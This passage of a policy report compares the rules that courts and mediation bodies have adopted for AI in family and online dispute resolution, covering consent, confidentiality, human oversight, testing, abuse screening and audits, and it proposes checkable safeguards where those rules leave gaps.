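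Couples would also be harder to survey well. Dana might rate a settlement highly on the day she signs because she is relieved it is over, then rate it poorly a year later when she learns what Sam's pension was worth. If Sam controls her phone, he may see her answers or write them himself. A questionnaire for the parents also won't capture whether the child affected by the plan thinks it is fair.

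Online experiments recruit people who can use a website comfortably, so they probably also miss people who struggle with computers. Singapore's translated notices and summaries are meant for some of the people these samples tend to miss. These people might give lower ratings because the technology confuses them, or higher ratings because a translation lets them understand the other side.

*Smart computers as judges*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project that will study data from automated dispute platforms and develop a theory of perceived fairness. For family services, researchers could also ask about fairness in the private interviews suggested earlier for a pilot in British Columbia, when a couple signs and again a year later. They should include couples who dropped out, and compare those who used AI with similar couples who had a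 human mediator.

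## Rules adopted by courts and mediation bodies

Courts and mediation bodies have begun to write rules on the use of AI, including where a mediator's software may send recordings of sessions. Couples usually can't tell where those recordings go. Most of the rules are advisory, and most are written for mediators rather than the companies that make the software.

### How binding the rules are

The guide for court users issued with the Singapore State Courts' *Registrar's Circular No. 9 of 2024* (2024) has the most force. Since 1 October 2024 it has applied to everyone involved in a court case, including self-represented parties in the Small Claims Tribunals and the family courts. If someone ignores it, the court can disregard their documents or order them to pay costs, and lawyers can face disciplinary action. The guide governs what people file and does not cover the AI tools that the courts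 run.

The Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, takes a lighter approach. Its two-page *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) lists nine principles for mediators to consider and includes no penalties. But one principle is that mediators should make sure a tool lets them comply with the Council's code of practice, which they must follow according to the Council's *Code of Practice and Guidance* page. A mediator whose software leaks a client's new address could therefore breach the code, even though the AI guidance is advisory.

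On 31 July 2026, Virginia's Judicial System issued a quick-reference guide for mediators, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*. It lists things to do and avoid, and contains no penalties.

In AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation*, "shall" leaves the mediator no discretion, while "should" allows exceptions only for a very strong reason. Nearly all the specific duties on technology, which the standards define to include AI, use "should". The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, and members of AFCC and the American Bar Association (ABA) need not follow them.

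The ABA's approval would have given the standards more weight. Its House of Delegates, which sets policy for the whole association, approved the previous version in the early 2000s. According to AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), the councils of the ABA's family law and dispute resolution sections endorsed the new version, and the House was due to consider it in February 2026. The American Bar Association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) records no vote on it, though the House did pass a proposal from the dispute resolution section on ombuds offices. AFCC lists the dispute resolution section, not the House, among the bodies that adopted the standards.

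The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) jointly issued the ICODR standards in 2022, which cover both platforms and practitioners. The international standards body ISO used these as the principles of ISO 32122, a voluntary standard for e-commerce disputes, published as *Transaction assurance in E-commerce* (2025). NCTDR's *ISO publishes new standard on ODR* describes the 2022 standards as "adopted in full", but ISO weakened the verbs, for example by changing "must" to "should" in the provision that platforms be open to audit.

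The table shows which safeguards each text contains. A dash means that the text has no specific provision.

| Safeguard | Family Mediation Council | Virginia's Judicial System | AFCC | ICODR and ISO | Singapore State Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and consent | Consent | Disclosure and consent | Informed consent | Disclosure | Disclosure if the court asks |
| Opting out | – | Yes | Parties can leave the mediation | – | – |
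| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human judgment | Check outputs manually | Review outputs critically | Keep technology in a supporting role | Human oversight | User verifies content |
| Competence and testing | Test before use and recheck after changes | Know the tool | Training and regular evaluation | Relevant expertise | Learn how the tool works |
| Abuse screening | Consider safeguarding risks | – | Screen each party separately | – | – |
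| Audit and complaints | – | Tell parties about data breaches | – | Audits open to users | Court can demand an explanation |

### Disclosure, consent and opting out

Parties can object to a tool only if they know about it. Virginia asks mediators to disclose the technology they use and get every party's informed consent. Under AFCC's standards, mediators should also explain the benefits, risks and alternatives before getting consent. In April, UMass Amherst (2026) announced guidance from NCTDR and ICODR for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators, which also recommends clear disclosure.

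In Singapore, by contrast, a party such as the laptop buyer can draft a claim with a chatbot and need not disclose it unless the court asks, because the buyer is responsible for the content either way. It is reasonable to treat parties and mediators differently, because the seller and the magistrate can challenge anything in the buyer's claim, while a mediator who presents a chatbot's proposal influences two people who think they are hearing a neutral human's idea.

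Some mediators disclose only certain uses of AI. In *A Brave New World* (2026), Jim Melamed, co-founder and general counsel of the website Mediate.com, describes a workshop for Massachusetts family mediators where he distinguished administrative uses, which a mediator may or may not disclose, from substantive ones, which require transparency. Scheduling is clearly administrative, while generating options for a 12-year-old's weekends, which Melamed demonstrated, is substantive. A summary of the last session falls in between, because if it omits one party's objection to selling the house, the next session may start from the assumption that both parties agreed to the sale.

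Virginia also covers the parties' own use of AI. Mediators there should set ground rules for everyone and consider that someone may be secretly using a tool. A ground rule might have helped Burns, the mediator who discovered only near the end that one party had been feeding the discussion into a chatbot. The Family Mediation Council's nine points cover only the mediator's tools.

A right to opt out may not let a party refuse the AI and keep the mediator. Virginia tells mediators to let people opt out of the mediation itself if any use of technology makes them uncomfortable, which could leave Dana choosing between the software and no mediator. The same guide also tells mediators not to use technology if a party is uncomfortable with it. Together, these instructions suggest that the mediator should drop the tool before Dana has to leave. AFCC's standards require mediators to tell people that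 they may withdraw at any time, but don't give them a right to continue with the same mediator without the AI. Consumers in the European Union will at least be able to request human review of an automated decision from 2028.

### Confidentiality and data

Every text in the table includes confidentiality, which protects people from having private information reach the other side, a software company or a court. Virginia's guide is the most practical. It lists six things to find out about a platform:

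- how it guards the parties' privacy
- where it stores information
- how long it keeps it
- how, if at all, it destroys it afterwards
- what encryption it uses
- whether the parties' data will help train it

The guide sensibly advises mediators to look for the answers in the platform's own settings and policies. It also says they can ask a general chatbot about its privacy protocols, which is poor advice because a chatbot can misstate its maker's policy. Singapore's guide is stricter on a similar point and does not allow people to verify one AI tool's output by asking another.

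AFCC's standards are inconsistent about data security. Under the confidentiality standard, the mediator "shall" protect digital information with robust measures, but under the technology standard, the mediator only "should". The technology standard recommends end-to-end encryption, so that only the people communicating can read the messages. This keeps outsiders from listening to a video call, but it doesn't protect against an AI assistant that has joined the call, since the assistant receives the conversation in readable form. The mediator still has to find out what the assistant's maker does with the conversation.

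Melamed recommends protecting confidentiality by contract instead of relying on existing legal privileges, and offers model AI clauses for the agreement that parties sign before mediation. Such a clause can stop one party from pasting the other's offer into a chatbot, or give the other party a claim if it happens. It can't bind a software company that never signed the agreement, and it may not stop a court from ordering someone to produce the chat.

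### Human judgment

The Family Mediation Council calls human oversight "critical" and tells mediators to check AI outputs manually. NCTDR and ICODR's 2026 guidance makes practitioners responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. These rules aim to keep people from passing on the software's mistakes, but neither specifies how much checking is enough.

Under ISO's standard, which is voluntary and covers only e-commerce, platforms should disclose "the role and magnitude of technology's influence" on the options people receive and on the final decision. If eBay had followed this rule, it would have told buyers that software granted every first appeal without anyone reading it. An arbitration provider could meet the rule by publishing how often its arbitrators depart from AI drafts.

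The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), which sells an AI arbitrator, has written its own rules for using AI. *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR* offers arbitrators, lawyers and administrators guidance on "human-centered" use. A provider knows its own system best, but it also has an interest in rules that its product can meet.

Singapore's courts limit which tasks AI may do. Chief Justice Menon described a traffic-light scheme to reporters in May 2026. Decisions and predictions are red, so the courts are not considering AI for them. Helping self-represented people present their arguments is amber, and translation and summaries are green. The Star reported Menon as saying that the courts are still cautiously evaluating amber uses. *Judge, AI* (Loh, 2026) defines amber slightly differently, as a zone where AI use needs closer human oversight.

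The scheme is easy to understand, and its red zone is a real limit. But it sorts uses by task, not by how well the software performs them or how much damage a mistake could do. A summary is green even though it could omit the buyer's best evidence, as in the two-party laptop example. Menon did not explain what test results would move a use between amber and green. Loh, a litigation lawyer in Singapore, would shrink the red zone to let AI decide simple, low-value disputes, as long as people could easily appeal to a human judge. Another AI might repeat the original error on appeal.

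Judges also have internal guidelines. In his speech *Pillars of a Modern Judiciary*, Singapore High Court judge Kwek (2026) lists the four risks that judges should guard against under these guidelines: hallucination and the risks to human reason, confidentiality and accountability. Kwek thinks "guidelines can only do so much" and puts more trust in appointing and training judges who feel responsible for their own reasoning. He also wants courts to build some friction into their systems. The provisional result suggested earlier for arbitrators would be one way to do this.

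### Competence and testing

A mediator who doesn't understand a tool may leave a harmful setting on or trust outputs that are often wrong. AFCC's standards therefore call for training and regular evaluations of the tools, and Virginia tells mediators not to use technology whose main functions they don't know. The Family Mediation Council asks for a full test before first use and a new check whenever the product or its terms change.

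None of these rules specifies a test or a pass mark, and a mediator working alone could not run a very informative test. If an AI note-taker makes a serious mistake in one session out of 50, a mediator who tries it in five practice sessions has a 90% chance of seeing no serious mistakes. The mediator would need about 150 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would make more sense for a professional body to test the popular tools once and share the results.

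The rules are also meant to preserve mediators' skills. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* warns that relying too much on outside technology could de-skill mediators and arbitrators and make mediation one-size-fits-all. The Family Mediation Council's first point is that mediators should not let AI erode their skills. Such erosion will be hard to notice, because a mediator who has stopped listening closely may still produce excellent notes.

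### Screening for abuse

AFCC's strongest rules here are in its standard on domestic abuse, which doesn't mention AI but would restrict it considerably. The separate, confidential screening described earlier and specific training on abuse are both mandatory ("shall") duties. An online questionnaire could help with the screening but could not replace the required separate meetings.

The rules are much less help to people whose service has no mediator. AFCC's standards treat AI as a tool that a mediator uses, and their training requirements are written for a person. amica has no mediator for most couples, and the first version of Adri ran without any human involvement. The ICODR standards cover platforms but don't require screening for abuse. A couple who choose the service with the least human help can therefore lose the best protection in these rules.

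The Family Mediation Council asks whether a tool creates safeguarding risks but does not list any. Two obvious risks are a recording that a controlling partner could obtain and an automatic message that reveals a private meeting.

### Audits and complaints

An audit can find mistakes that the parties never noticed. The ICODR standards require platforms to be auditable and to make the audit available to users. People must oversee the audits to identify bias, and must tell users what they found. Buyers could then learn, for example, that a shop's returns clause had been repeatedly misread, as in the case described earlier.

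However, the standards depend on self-certification, which no outside auditor has to check. A platform declares that it complies and promises to answer questions about how it does so. In return, it can appear at the top of NCTDR's list of providers, although neither NCTDR nor ICODR endorses the platforms listed.

People also need to know when something has gone wrong. Virginia's guide and the ICODR and ISO standards require or recommend telling the parties about data breaches, but the guide has no equivalent provision for summaries that misstate someone's position. Singapore's courts can require a person who files a bad document to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they checked those parts. This helps the other party but gives nobody a way to complain about the courts' own summary tool.

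### A family mediator wants an AI note-taker

Suppose Dana and Sam live in England, and their mediator wants software that joins, records, transcribes and summarizes video sessions. To follow the Family Mediation Council's nine points, she would go through several steps.

She would start with the sixth point, which is to research thoroughly how the tool works. She needs to know whether it runs on her computer or in the cloud, where it stores recordings, whether its maker trains on them and which other programs it can reach. If it has access to her calendar, it might automatically join her private screening call with Dana. The seventh point is to check the settings, where she could turn off automatic joining, training on client data and any feature that emails the summary to everyone invited. The eighth is to test the tool first, perhaps by asking two colleagues to act out a session.

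Under the second and third points, she would update her privacy notice to cover the recordings and make sure that the tool complies with data protection law and the Council's code.

The fourth point concerns how the tool would affect the mediation. Dana may say less about money if she sees a recording light. A summary that reads "Sam proposed a solution, but Dana complained" could make the mediator look biased, even though the mediator didn't write it. The fifth point requires the clients' consent to the tool and to any storage of their data. The guidance doesn't tell the mediator to ask them separately, but she should, because Dana might agree in front of Sam to something she would refuse alone.

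Under the first point, the mediator must check the output manually after each session. Suppose Dana says she can't manage alternate weekends and the summary records that she can. The mediator will probably catch that from memory. But to find everything the summary left out of a 90-minute session, she would have to replay the whole session, which probably takes longer than writing her own notes. Sending the summary of a joint session to both clients for correction would be quicker. Under the ninth point, she must repeat the checks when the software or its terms change.

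A careful mediator would probably use the tool only in joint sessions and delete each recording once everyone had corrected the summary. Another mediator could ask the couple for consent together, record the private meetings as well, keep everything for years and skim each summary for a minute. She could still claim to have considered all nine points, because the guidance sets no limit on storage, has no special rule for private meetings and doesn't define a proper check of the summaries.

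### What the rules leave out

Three safeguards would address failures that researchers have already found or that operators could easily measure. None of the texts in the table requires them, and UMass Amherst's account of the 2026 guidance doesn't mention them.

No rule requires a side-swapping test, which checks whether a model changes its answer when the other party tells the story. The ICODR and ISO standards call for efforts to prevent bias, and Virginia warns mediators not to assume that outputs are neutral. The test would be an easy way to act on both, but a platform can meet the wording of either without it.

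Platforms can also keep their software's error rates private. The closest rule is ISO's recommendation that audits identify the measures of performance and disclose how accurate and precise those measures are. This covers the accuracy of the measures, not of the software. A platform could report that 90% of users were satisfied, with a margin of error of three points, without disclosing how often its summaries omit a defense. AFCC's standards advise mediators not to advertise settlement rates, which is sensible because a high rate may come from pressure to settle, but no rule requires or recommends publishing a better figure instead.

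The third gap is in reporting harm. If an AI summary leads Dana to sign away part of a pension, the mediator doesn't have to report it to the Family Mediation Council or the software's maker. The Council acknowledges that incorrect use could worsen conflicts, but its guidance doesn't give mediators a way to report such cases. Ten mediators could therefore have the same problem with the same note-taker and each think it was an isolated case.

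### Principles or specific rules?

The Family Mediation Council says it can't practically issue guidance on individual tools because there are so many, they change quickly and they work in different ways. This is a good argument, because instructions for one note-taker's settings could be wrong after the next update, and a mediator who followed them might feel safe when she wasn't. Menon similarly argued that a court could hardly enforce detailed rules on who may use AI now that it is part of ordinary software such as Microsoft Word, and that it is more sensible to hold people responsible for what they file. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, written by a mediator, describes principles as a support for the mediator's own judgment, not a replacement for it.

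Nobody can check whether someone has followed a principle like "human oversight is critical". The careful and careless mediators described above would give a client the same answer about whether they followed the guidance. General principles also don't last very long. The American Arbitration Association has already replaced the principles it issued in November 2023. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) launched a guideline in March 2025 and was asking for suggestions to update it a year later (Ciarb, *Call for feedback*, 2026).

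A rule can be specific without naming a tool. "Delete recordings within 14 days", "never record a screening meeting" and "tell both clients about any serious error" would still apply when note-taking tools change. So would a requirement that vendors run the side-swapping test on 100 disputes after every model change and publish how many answers changed. Singapore's guide, for example, is neutral about which tools people use but requires them to verify that every case they cite exists, which a judge can check in minutes.

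Detailed rules are a burden, especially for a mediator who works alone and has no technical staff. If compliance takes days, she may give up a useful tool or use it without telling anyone. The fairest division of responsibility would give mediators a few short, checkable duties and leave testing to vendors and professional bodies, which can spread the cost over thousands of cases.

### Evidence of compliance and enforcement

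There is very little evidence that anyone follows or enforces these rules. Most are too new to have much of a record. Virginia's guide, for example, was four months old in early December 2026. The Family Mediation Council, Virginia's courts and AFCC published their texts without a plan to measure compliance. Kwek described Singapore's circular and internal guidelines almost two years after the circular took effect, but mentioned no case of a court imposing a penalty under the circular.

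Courts have acted without AI-specific rules, as in the Quebec case, where invented citations revealed that the arbitrator had used AI. A mediator who doesn't check an AI-generated summary leaves no similar evidence.

Professional bodies could look for such failures without waiting for a complaint. The Family Mediation Council could pick 50 mediators at random each year and ask for their consent wording, their software settings and a record of their last test. It could also compare a few AI summaries with the recordings, if the clients agreed and the recordings still existed. The results would show whether mediators follow the nine points and which points are too vague to follow.
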